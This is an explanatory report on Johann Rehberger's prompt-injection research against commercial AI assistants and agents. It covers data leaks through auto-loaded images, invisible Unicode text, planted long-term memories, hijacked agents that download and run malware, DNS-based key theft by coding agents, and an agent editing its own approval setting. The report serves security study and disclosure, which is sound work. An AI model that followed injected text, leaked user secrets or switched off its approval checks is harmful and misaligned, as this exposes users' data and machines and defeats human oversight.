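# Johann Rehberger's research on prompt injection in AI applications

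## Who Johann Rehberger is and how the research is done

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher known for showing that text planted in a web page, an email or a document can take over a commercial AI product. In this technique, called prompt injection, text that reaches a language model's input makes the application act against its developer's or user's wishes. Since 2023, Rehberger has demonstrated it on products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and others, reported the flaws to the companies, and published the findings on a personal blog, Embrace The Red.

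The blog is a sideline to Rehberger's job. *Speaker Profile*, which the Chaos Computer Club published for its 2025 hacker congress, lists him as Red Team Director at the video game company Electronic Arts. *Johann Rehberger*, a directory entry on The Org, dates the appointment to November 2021. A red team attacks its own organization, with permission, to find weaknesses before an outsider does.

### From red teaming to language models

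Rehberger described his career in a podcast interview, Strike Graph's *Hijacking AI Memory* (2025). He began as a development consultant at Microsoft Austria, working on web applications and databases, and then moved to the database division at the company's headquarters in Redmond. He says he wrote code slowly because he kept thinking of everything that could go wrong, and that the same habit made him quick at spotting faults in other people's code. Microsoft's security team noticed and recruited him. He then founded a red team for Azure Data, the part of Microsoft's cloud that at the time included its machine-learning service, built another at Uber, and helped start a company before joining Electronic Arts. He has also taught ethical hacking at the University of Washington and contributed to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

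His book, *Cybersecurity Attacks: Red Team Strategies*, came out in April 2020. Most of it deals with running an offensive security team and hunting for stolen or misplaced credentials, but Packt's contents page shows that it already had a section called "Attacking artificial intelligence and machine learning". Rehberger felt at the time that he had used machine learning without understanding it. He spent three or four months on books, videos and online courses, then built his own system to attack. This was Husky AI, a website where anyone could upload a picture and an image classifier would decide whether it showed a husky.

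The Machine Learning Attack Series, which began on the blog in September 2020, covers how Husky AI, an image classifier, was built and then attacked. Some of the attacks are specific to machine learning, such as altering an image slightly until the classifier gets it wrong, while others would work on almost any software. One of the first flaws Rehberger noticed was that the standard functions for loading a model file did not check its integrity, so an intruder who could overwrite the file could install a doctored model, which would load without any warning. Writing as wunderwuzzi23 in *Machine Learning Attack Series*, he concluded that weak access control and exposed credentials put AI systems at risk alongside the specialized attacks. He came to think that many of the threats arose where models were connected to other software, an area between the work of academic researchers, who studied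 models, and security engineers, who studied software.

Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, first covered language models in April 2022 with *GPT-3 and Phishing Attacks*, an article on how criminals might use OpenAI's GPT-3 to write fraudulent emails. At the end, Rehberger revealed that GPT-3 had written the article. In early 2023, the blog turned to attacks on the models themselves with *AI Injections*. Microsoft had built Bing Chat into its Edge browser and let it read whatever page the user had open, so the post explained that anyone who could put text on a web page could now give the chatbot instructions. The post included a harmless instruction in letters one pixel high, so that readers could point Bing Chat at the page and watch its behaviour change.

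### What prompt injection is

The flaw comes from how an application sends text to a model. A language model keeps nothing between calls, as Rehberger explained in *Prompt Injections in the Wild* (2023), his slides for a Taiwanese hacker conference. The application therefore has to send everything with each call. It starts with the developer's instructions, which set out the assistant's role and rules and often the tools it may use, then adds the conversation so far and the user's latest request. If the request concerns a web page or an email, the application includes that text too. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and predicts what should come next.

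Some of those tokens come from people the developer trusts and some from strangers, but the model cannot reliably tell which are which. A developer can put markers around the untrusted part, and OpenAI's guidance at the time recommended quotation marks or hash signs. Rehberger wrote of this advice in his slides, "These mitigations do not work!" The markers are only text, which the model weighs along with everything else, including any text that contradicts them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later described the same fault in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C wrote that developers join their instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two, but that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

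Rehberger also infers that a model that gets better at following instructions gets better at following an attacker's instructions. He reasons from how models work, and the extent to which training can offset this effect would have to be measured.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Rehberger gives the example of a restaurant's ordering chatbot. A customer who has just been told that a drink is two dollars types that it is on sale for nothing, and the bot changes the bill to zero. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who leaves instructions in material that the model will read later. For example, when a user asks for a summary of a page, the person who wrote the page can influence what the assistant does with the user's data and accounts. Most of Rehberger's published findings concern indirect prompt injection.

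Jailbreaking means prompting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, and people often confuse it with prompt injection. The two overlap, since a user who overrides the developer's instructions has done both. But most jailbreaks work on the model itself, as Rehberger pointed out in the early post on Embrace The Red, and would succeed with no application around it. A prompt injection, strictly speaking, needs software that joins text from different sources before sending it to the model. The model maker is responsible for fixing jailbreaks, but responsibility for injections also falls on whoever built the application and decided what the model's output could trigger.

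Rehberger credits others with discovering prompt injection. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) writes that the security company Preamble found it first, reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as a "command injection" vulnerability, and went public later that year. Meanwhile, Riley Goodside drew attention to it by posting examples, and the programmer Simon Willison gave it its present name that September. Kai Greshake and colleagues then worked out the indirect form in a paper on the risks of applications feeding untrusted data to a model. In one early demonstration, a website silently turned Bing Chat into a con artist that extracted personal information from the visitor. Willison (2023), in *1st March 2023*, called letting chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

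The term "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname, an attacker can type something that ends the surname and starts a new command. When done properly, sending the command and the surname to the database separately always prevents this, because the database then treats the surname as a value whatever characters it contains.

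In early 2023 Rehberger stressed prompt injection's similarity to older attacks such as SQL injection, since a language model also takes untrusted data "and just runs with it". Even then he thought it would be very difficult to separate instructions from data in a language model, and he compared prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of a person. By the end of 2024 his main point was the difference. He wrote in *Trust No AI* that developers can get precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but not prompt injection, which has no deterministic fix, meaning one guaranteed to work every time. Filters and training may make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can try again.

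The NCSC reached the same position in December 2025. It warned that the flaw may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should concentrate on limiting the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Without a cure, vendors have to close the particular routes by which the flaw does harm, and much of Rehberger's work is finding those routes.

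### From threat model to public post

Rehberger begins his search with threat modelling, which he practised for years on databases and cloud services. He draws how data moves through a system and looks for trust boundaries, the places where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. He told Strike Graph that the drawing can be informal and that a whiteboard is enough. For a chat assistant, this means asking which outsiders can get text into the prompt and what the application will do with the output.

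Rehberger sometimes considers how a feature could be attacked before it is released. He expected OpenAI to give ChatGPT a long-term memory and had already wondered how the company would protect it. He was driving when the feature appeared, and stopped at a coffee shop to try it. He looked up how ChatGPT called its new memory tool, then tested whether text from outside the conversation could trigger it. The payload was a false statement that he was 102 years old. ChatGPT stored it and repeated it when he asked his age in a new conversation.

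That is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, made without harming real users. Rehberger runs his on live products, which matters for prompt injection. Testing a model in isolation would show only that it can be misled, which is already well known. Whether an attacker can exploit that depends on the software around the model, such as whether the chat window loads images from unknown websites or whether a plugin requires the user's approval before it sends an email.

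Rehberger next reports the flaw privately to the vendor and allows time for a fix before publishing, a practice known as responsible disclosure. Microsoft took from February to July 2024 to fix a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant, whereas a problem in Google Docs that he reported in June 2023 was still open when *Trust No AI* appeared eighteen months later. He then publishes a blog post, and often a video or conference talk, explaining the attack and what the vendor did about it. The slides for his 2023 talk *New Important Instructions* list seven products that had leaked data in the same way, along with each vendor's response.

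A proof of concept shows that a given version of a product had the flaw on the day of the test. A single working attack refutes any assurance that the product is safe against it, and gives the vendor something to reproduce and fix. But a video of one successful attack does not show whether it works nine times in ten or once in fifty. Attacks on language models do not behave the same way each time. Rehberger noticed from the start that a plain greeting sometimes got a chatbot's attention, while at other times the wording had to be more specific. A proof of concept also does not show how often criminals use the method, or whether they use it at all.

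A blog like this mostly reports attacks that worked, so readers can't use the number of posts to estimate what share of AI products are vulnerable. *Trust No AI* does record one failure. Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of tool calls, which are a model's requests for the surrounding software to perform an action, and found that OpenAI had foreseen this and capped the loop at ten.

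Finding the same flaw in many products partly makes up for this. The same paper lists eleven products, from five companies, in which Rehberger found that an injected instruction could leak data through the automatic loading of an image. Eleven demonstrations still don't establish a rate, but they make it hard to blame one careless team and suggest that much of the industry shared a design habit.

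### The ordering of the findings in *Trust No AI*

By December 2024 the blog held dozens of such cases, and *Trust No AI* organized Rehberger's documented findings under the three properties that security policies traditionally protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The paper contains no new experiments. One of his stated aims was to narrow the gap between academic and industry research that he had noticed while building Husky AI.

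Some of the cases involve confidentiality, which means keeping private information secret. In one, a ChatGPT plugin called Chat with Code could act on a user's account at GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. ChatGPT followed text on a web page as instructions, and the plugin treated the resulting tool call as the user's request. A visit to the page was enough to make the user's private code repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin.

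Integrity means protecting information against improper change. The unresolved Google Docs problem is an integrity failure, because instructions hidden in a document made the AI feature replace an accurate summary with a scam message urging the reader to call a phone number. Rehberger acknowledges that the category fits language models awkwardly, since their output varies and contains errors even without an attack. Vendors seemed to have settled on a notice that AI makes mistakes, which leaves the user to detect the fraud.

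Availability means a system is ready when someone needs it. Rehberger found this the least discussed of the three in connection with prompt injection, and his examples are milder. In one, text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarize that email.

The headings sort the cases by harm, which helps an organization decide how much a flaw matters, but they are less good at separating one flaw from another. Planted memories in ChatGPT appear under both confidentiality, because they could leak every later conversation, and availability, because they could make the assistant refuse to answer at all. Both harms were possible because OpenAI let the model write to long-term memory without asking the user to confirm.

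## Demonstrations on chat assistants: leaked data, invisible text and planted memories

### Leaks through images

Rehberger found that at least eleven products could leak data by loading images automatically, with no malware and no click from the user. Chat assistants format their replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To include a picture, the model writes its web address, and the user's browser or app fetches the file. A web address can carry extra text after the file name, and the server receives that text with the request. An attacker's instructions can therefore make the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server and add private text from the conversation to it. When the reply appears, the browser or app requests the image and sends the text to the attacker. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user may see nothing. Security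 researchers call this kind of leak data exfiltration.

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, published the attack before Rehberger did. His *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* warned about careless copying and pasting. As Willison (2023) summarized the method that April, a web page adds instructions to whatever text a visitor copies, and the visitor then pastes them into ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* credits Samoilenko and Rehberger with finding the flaw independently.

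In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger showed that a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Microsoft's chatbot leak other text from the same page, without the user pasting anything. The injected instructions took effect at once but leaked data only after two turns of conversation, which showed that an attacker could keep control as the conversation continued. Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and a similar one to OpenAI the next day, and went on to find the same kind of flaw elsewhere.

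| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and announced a fix on 15 June | Images load only from a few Microsoft addresses |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | OpenAI called image loading a feature and declined to change it | Partial, December 2023: the web app checks addresses first |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | Anthropic closed the report on 26 July | Images load only when the user clicks |
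| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | Google confirmed a fix on 19 October | Apparently a filter on data in image addresses |
| Google NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it after 132 days | Google fixed it in April 2024, days after Rehberger published |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | GitHub already knew of the flaw and confirmed a fix on 12 June | Markdown images no longer load |
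| Google AI Studio | By August 2024 (a recurrence) | Google gave no date for a fix until Rehberger complained publicly | Within 24 hours, image code appeared as plain text |
| Grok (iOS app) | Late 2024 | xAI closed the report as "Informational" | Partial, after publication: less data in the first image address |

For eight months, OpenAI refused to fix the vulnerability. Its staff told Rehberger that image loading was a feature, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the formal decision as "won't fix". Anthropic had a fix for Claude within two weeks of the report, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (2023).

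In the later cases, an attacker needs to control only a small part of what the assistant reads. NotebookLM answers questions about files that a user uploads. In Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, the user uploads a customer list in which one customer has put instructions in her own description field. Asking about that customer sent another customer's email address and code to an outside server, and a variant took sales figures from a second document. In Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*, Rehberger tested Google's workbench for developers with a set of employee performance reviews. One doctored review caused the tool to send out summaries of all the others, one image request at a time. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, the instructions were in a comment in a source code file that the programmer had asked the assistant to explain.

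### Blocking the address

The most dependable fix is a Content Security Policy, which requires no change to the model. The policy is a web page's list of the places from which the browser may load material. Microsoft's list for Bing Chat allowed images from four of its own addresses. An injection can still make the model write the attacker's address, but the browser won't contact it, so no data leaves by that route. The wording of the injection makes no difference, because the browser does not interpret it.

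The protection depends on which addresses the list allows. Google already had such a policy when Rehberger tested Bard with the researchers Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, but its list allowed whole families of Google addresses. One of these families hosts small programs that any Google user can write. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how the three used one of these programs to receive a user's conversation. The browser allowed the connection because the address belonged to Google, even though an outsider controlled the program there.

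OpenAI instead changed the ChatGPT web app in December 2023 to check with an OpenAI server whether each image address was safe before loading it. The day before this change, Rehberger had demonstrated the leak on a consenting volunteer using a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can configure and share. The volunteer did not have to open a poisoned document, because whoever builds a custom GPT writes its instructions. Those instructions can also tell it to ask for passwords.

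Willison (2023) welcomed the change but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside addresses. Rehberger described the drawbacks in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The app itself had to check whether an address was safe, and the iPhone app lacked this step, so it still loaded every image. Rehberger warned that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately, and in 2024 the company released Android and macOS apps without it. A check on OpenAI's servers would have covered every app. Rehberger guessed that the company had put it in the app for speed, because ChatGPT displays its replies as the model writes them.

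The check also let some outside addresses through. Rehberger tried 36 on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, though he couldn't find out why. That was enough to leak a short word slowly. By 2025 he had found a much wider gap. He reported in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that OpenAI's check trusted a cloud-hosting domain where anyone can rent storage and read its access logs. ChatGPT had also begun adding material from recent conversations to the prompt, so one poisoned PDF could expose past chats as well as the current one. Rehberger had told OpenAI about this and other gaps in October 2024. The security company Tenable (2025) independently found similar weaknesses, and its advisory recorded no fix.

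OpenAI now treats the problem as a security matter. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry private data and describes safeguards the company has built. Related flaws keep appearing, however. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Permiso Security had found that ChatGPT still automatically fetched images from pages it had just summarized and displayed those pages' links as clickable parts of its own reply. Underhill's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (2025) reports that GitHub Copilot Chat leaked private code again in 2025, through a flaw that Omer Mayraz found and GitHub fixed. Willison reports that in 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in a Claude web-reading tool that Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks.

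### Text that people cannot see

ASCII smuggling hides text in Unicode characters that people cannot see but language models can read or write. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a Tags block with a counterpart for each basic English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Most programs display nothing for these characters, but language models still receive them as input. Rehberger supposes that the models learned to interpret the characters because they occurred in the training data.

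Riley Goodside discovered that models follow instructions written this way. Cisco dates his announcement to 11 January 2024. In his demonstration, a user pasted ordinary-looking text into ChatGPT, and invisible instructions in the text made ChatGPT generate a picture. Rehberger then worked on getting a model to write text that its user cannot see. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* credits someone called Kai with pointing out this possibility. Rehberger built a public tool for encoding and decoding such text and a custom GPT that produced it on request.

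Invisible output weakens a common safeguard, human approval of an assistant's actions, because someone who checks a message before forwarding it can't see the hidden passage. Rehberger recommends that applications remove the Tags characters from everything entering and leaving the model. OpenAI dealt with the problem itself, while Anthropic did not regard it as a security risk when Rehberger reported it, according to his 2024 slides, Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions*. Application developers using Anthropic's models therefore had to filter the characters themselves, he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*.

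In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) later measured how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models obey invisible text. He asked them 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 responses. The instructions were encoded either in the Tags block or in a binary code made of zero-width characters. The two OpenAI models obeyed the Tags version in only 0.1% of trials, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% for Claude Opus 4. Graves suspects this is because the companies' models split text into tokens differently, but a filter at OpenAI, like the one Rehberger describes, would produce the same pattern. GPT-5.2 obeyed the binary version in 21% of trials, so its protection against the Tags encoding did not extend to the binary code.

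Those averages overstate the danger from a poisoned web page. In most of Graves's trials, the developer's instructions mentioned the hidden text or explained how to decode it. An outsider who controls only a web page could not add such a hint. Without one, models followed the hidden instructions at most 1.1% of the time, or up to 11% if they could run code to decode the characters. Across all the encoded trials, the ability to run code raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 0.8% to 49%.

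### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Rehberger's most elaborate attack on an office assistant used invisible text to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's email and documents. He reported on 17 January 2024 that Copilot could read and write hidden characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the severity would be higher if the flaw were part of a longer attack, and in February he sent Microsoft an example.

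Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that begins with an email containing instructions. When the victim asks Copilot about the email, Copilot follows the instructions and searches the mailbox for other messages without asking permission. It then writes a harmless-looking link to the attacker's site, with the contents of a stolen message added to the address in invisible characters. If the victim clicks the link, the browser sends those contents to the attacker. Rehberger demonstrated this with sales figures, and later with the one-time login codes that the workplace chat service Slack sends by email.

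Copilot treated a stranger's email as a request from the user, and the search function accepted Copilot's request without a further check. After the Bing Chat report, Microsoft had stopped images from loading automatically, so Rehberger needed the link. The attack was less certain to work than an image leak because the victim had to click.

Microsoft asked for until the end of May to fix the problem, and Rehberger dropped the subject from his April talk. His demonstration had stopped working by early July, and he published in August with Microsoft's agreement. He had advised the company to stop automatic tool calls, hidden characters and, ideally, clickable links. Copilot no longer displayed the links, but prompt injection still worked, and Microsoft did not answer when he asked what else it had changed.

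Copilot also had access to the user's name, job title and manager. Rehberger used this to write instructions that take effect only when a chosen person opens the email, so a chief executive might get a false summary while everyone else gets a correct one. The attack is hard to investigate because a security analyst who opens the same message will probably see nothing wrong.

Other researchers have since found more ways to take data from assistants with access to private accounts. The security company Varonis found three Copilot flaws in 2026 that a single link could trigger, according to United Nations University. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reported that Zvika Babo of Radware had made ChatGPT leak data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT flaws in December 2025, about three months after Radware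 reported them.

### Planted memories and SpAIware

The attacks described so far end with the conversation or document that started them. With long-term memory, an attack can continue into later conversations, because ChatGPT adds what it has stored about a user to the prompt of each new one.

In May 2024, soon after ChatGPT's memory feature appeared, Rehberger tested three ways for a stranger's text to reach it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reports that instructions in a linked Google document could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones, and that instructions in an uploaded image could also write memories. ChatGPT read web pages but at first refused to store anything from them, and the methods Rehberger then found worked only some of the time. They sometimes worked, so OpenAI had not simply disabled the memory tool once ChatGPT had read a web page. Rehberger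 guessed that the company was using a second call to a language model to check text for instructions. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, since an outsider could alter information stored in a user's account.

The following month he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined planted memories with the image leak. He called it SpAIware, his name for malicious instructions that are stored in an assistant's long-term memory and affect later conversations. The user asks ChatGPT's macOS app about a web page, and text on the page makes ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory. From then on, the prompt of every new conversation includes that instruction, even after the user closes the page. ChatGPT follows it by adding the user's latest message and its own answer to the address of an invisible image.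 The app lacks the address check, so it requests the image and leaks the text.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, and Rehberger published the attack that month in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The fix stopped the app from loading the attacker's image, but web pages and documents could still write to memory, so an attacker could still plant false information, or instructions that would become useful if another way to leak data appeared. At the Black Hat Europe conference that December, Rehberger showed a planted memory that made ChatGPT keep returning to a server for new instructions. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Tenable had found seven more ChatGPT flaws that could expose memories and chat histories, and that OpenAI had fixed some of them.

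The planted memory that made ChatGPT refuse to answer also persisted in new conversations. To fix this, the user has to suspect that a memory is the cause, then find and delete it in the settings. ChatGPT displays a "Memory updated" notice, but only after it has stored the memory.

Rehberger's demonstrations showed that memory attacks were possible, and a controlled study has since measured how often they succeed. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether a document, web page or code repository could make an assistant store a false memory about its user, and whether the assistant would later retrieve it and act on it. Assistants using GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, and those using Kimi-K2.6 did so in up to 95%. When the false memory was stored, the assistant went on to take the action the attacker wanted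 in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

The first two figures are maximums, and the last range excludes failed attempts, so multiplying them would not give an overall success rate. Even so, they make it hard to dismiss Rehberger's results as luck with an early version of one product. The study's attacks also relied on false facts rather than commands, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions could easily miss a plausible statement about the user's preferences.

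### What the application adds

In late 2024 Rehberger tried most of these techniques on xAI's chatbot Grok. It followed instructions in other people's posts on X, in images and in PDFs, and it could read and write invisible text. Because xAI had put each user's name and region in the prompt, a document could also be written to target particular users. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a PDF about Albert Einstein that Grok summarized correctly for a user called Mike, while telling a user called Johann that Einstein had said the Earth was flat.

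Grok's iOS app also leaked conversations through images. xAI at first said it could not reproduce the leak. After Rehberger's original demonstration stopped working, he found a second version, and three volunteers each reproduced it on the first try. xAI replied that the flaw had no practical impact. A day or two after he published, the company limited what the first image address could contain, but the app still loaded images from any server. A separate Grok app released in January 2025 had the same flaw. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported a different leak in Grok, which used encrypted instructions and exposed names, locations and chat histories. That leak was still unpatched, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026).

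Two of Rehberger's other findings involved software that treated a model's output as code. The website of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek ran web code that an injection had made the model write, which let an attacker take over the user's account. Command-line tools had a similar weakness. Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, act on invisible control codes that change colours, move the cursor or copy text to the clipboard. Rehberger showed that an injection could make a model output these codes to interfere with the terminal or leak data. Developers can prevent this by converting the codes to visible symbols before displaying them.

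Rehberger found that Grok's iOS app could leak data through images, a flaw its web app did not have. Similarly, ChatGPT's macOS app loaded image addresses without the checks that its web app made. In both products, the same injected text could mislead the assistant in either app, but a conversation leaked only if the app fetched the image. Ordinary features such as pictures, links, mailbox search and memory let a misled model cause a data breach because the application acted on whatever the model wrote.

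## Tests of agents that browse, run commands and write code

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by browsing, running commands or editing files. When a stranger's text misleads a chat assistant, the user gets a false answer, or the chat window leaks data by loading outside content. An agent also has permissions, often to access the user's accounts or run programs on the user's computer, and a stranger who can direct the agent can use them.

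### Claude Computer Use and ChatGPT Operator

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, which looks at screenshots of a desktop, decides what to do next, and can click, type and run commands. Within days Rehberger tried to make it install malware. He set up a server running Sliver, which TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* describes as a legitimate tool for security testers that criminals often misuse to control other people's computers. He then sent Claude to a web page that presented a malicious program as a support tool.

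Claude had refused some earlier attempts, but it followed a plain request on this page to download and run the file. When it couldn't find the download, it searched the computer, then changed the file's permissions so that it would run. The computer connected to Rehberger's server, and he gained control of it. He calls agents and computers hijacked this way "ZombAIs", which is also the title of his Embrace The Red post.

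Claude treated a web page's text as a request from its user, and the software around it carried out each step without requiring anyone's approval. Anthropic had warned customers to keep the tool away from sensitive data because of prompt injection. Rehberger (2025) says in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a December 2025 talk, that Anthropic closed his report as "Informative" because the warning already covered the risk. Customers therefore had to isolate the computer themselves.

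OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, had more safeguards when Rehberger tested it in early 2025. On some sensitive pages it told the user to watch what it was doing. It also asked for confirmation in the chat before certain actions, and a separate screen could interrupt it when it moved between websites.

Rehberger asked Operator to look into a GitHub issue, a public problem report that strangers can file on most software projects. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how text in the issue sent the agent to the settings page of a logged-in account on the forum Hacker News. Operator copied the account's private email address and typed it into a page that Rehberger controlled. Operator usually asked before submitting a form, but this page transmitted the text as it was typed, so the address leaked without a form submission. A similar attack took a home address and phone number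 from Booking.com.

The safeguards did stop other attacks. When Rehberger tried to make Operator change account information by pressing an "update" button, it generally asked for confirmation. It once changed his GitHub status without asking, but he could not repeat this. He sent OpenAI his demonstrations about three weeks before he published in February 2025. They worked quite reliably for roughly the first two weeks, then stopped. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed.

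### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published new findings almost every day in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, mostly about coding agents, which read a software project, edit its files and run commands. The series covered agents that run on the programmer's own computer (Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Amp, Cline, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro), agents that run in the cloud (ChatGPT Codex, Google Jules and Devin), and OpenHands, which can run in either place. It also covered ChatGPT, the general-purpose agent Manus, research agents and an Anthropic tool for giving models access to files.

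Rehberger chose the products in the series and tested them himself. One aim of the series was to encourage unresponsive vendors to act, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). Rehberger did not run a fixed set of attacks on every product or use a common measure of success, so the results cannot be used to rank the products. Five products (Amp, Devin, Jules, Amazon Q and Windsurf) account for 16 of the 29 posts. Some agents also share models, so a weakness in one model can appear in several products. Amazon Q, for example, ran on Anthropic's Claude when he tested it.

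The survey is better evidence about design. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first fifteen posts and found the same few faults in different companies' products.

One such fault was exempting the wrong commands from approval. Agents that run on a programmer's computer often ask for approval before running a command, except for commands their developers consider harmless. Amazon Q exempted commands it classed as read-only, including a file-search command that can also start other programs. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, instructions in a source code file could therefore make Amazon Q run any program on the computer without the programmer's consent. Amazon fixed this by requiring approval for the command.

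Several cloud agents had unrestricted access to the internet. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how a web page made Cognition's agent Devin download and run a program that gave Rehberger control of Devin's machine. Devin also had a tool for publishing websites so that users could preview them. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, an injection made Devin use this tool to publish the machine's files. Devin refused some versions of the attack, but Rehberger found one that it followed consistently.

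OpenAI had been more careful with Codex, which had no internet access by default and let users specify which addresses it could contact. But users could also choose a preset list of 71 domains for downloading software. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* reports that one of these domains belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, where anyone can rent a server. Rehberger rented one and used it to control the agent's machine. OpenAI had made the same mistake with ChatGPT's image check, by allowing a domain that outsiders could use.

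Many agents could also read passwords or access keys that their tasks did not require. Devin could leak these secrets through its browser, its command line and images in its replies, among other routes, so blocking one route would not have protected them. OpenHands advised people who ran it locally to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still leak anything inside it. The sandbox also did not stop leaks through images, because the user's computer requested the images from outside the sandbox, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. Rehberger hijacked OpenHands with the same web page that had hijacked Claude Computer Use, changing only the program it offered.

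Connections to other tools added more weaknesses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data through programs called servers. Anthropic's server for file access was supposed to keep a model within chosen folders, but it checked only how a folder's path began, so another folder whose path started with the same characters could pass. This was an ordinary programming error that would have existed even if models could resist every injection. Elad Beber reported it independently.

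### The AI kill chain

During the series, Rehberger introduced the term "AI kill chain" for the sequence of prompt injection, confused deputy and automatic tool call. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The automatic tool call matters because a misled agent can do much less if a person must approve each action.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw in the agent that allows all three steps. A programmer asks Claude Code to examine a file that contains an attacker's instructions (the prompt injection). Claude Code then acts as the confused deputy, using its permission to read the project's files to collect a secret key for the attacker. Finally, it sends the key out by running a network command that its developers had exempted from approval (an automatic tool call).

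The leak uses the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Before a computer can contact a named site, it has to look up the site's numerical address, and that request eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain and the name includes a secret, the attacker receives the secret with the request. The command appears harmless because it only looks up an address or tests a connection, but the attacker gets the data even if no connection follows.

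Rehberger found the exempt commands in the product's code and used Claude to identify four that an attacker could misuse. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and recommended that Anthropic require approval for those commands. Anthropic released a fix eleven days later. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) rates it 7.1 out of 10, or high severity, and attributes it to an overly broad list of safe commands. As of August 2025, the record showed no known exploitation. Requiring approval would let a programmer who noticed what a command did block it before the data left, though a file could still mislead Claude.

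### Settings the agent could change

Requiring a user's approval offers little protection if the agent can turn that requirement off. GitHub Copilot could edit files in a programmer's project without asking, including the file that contained its approval setting. An injection could make Copilot change the setting and then run commands without consent. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how this could give an attacker control of the programmer's computer. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

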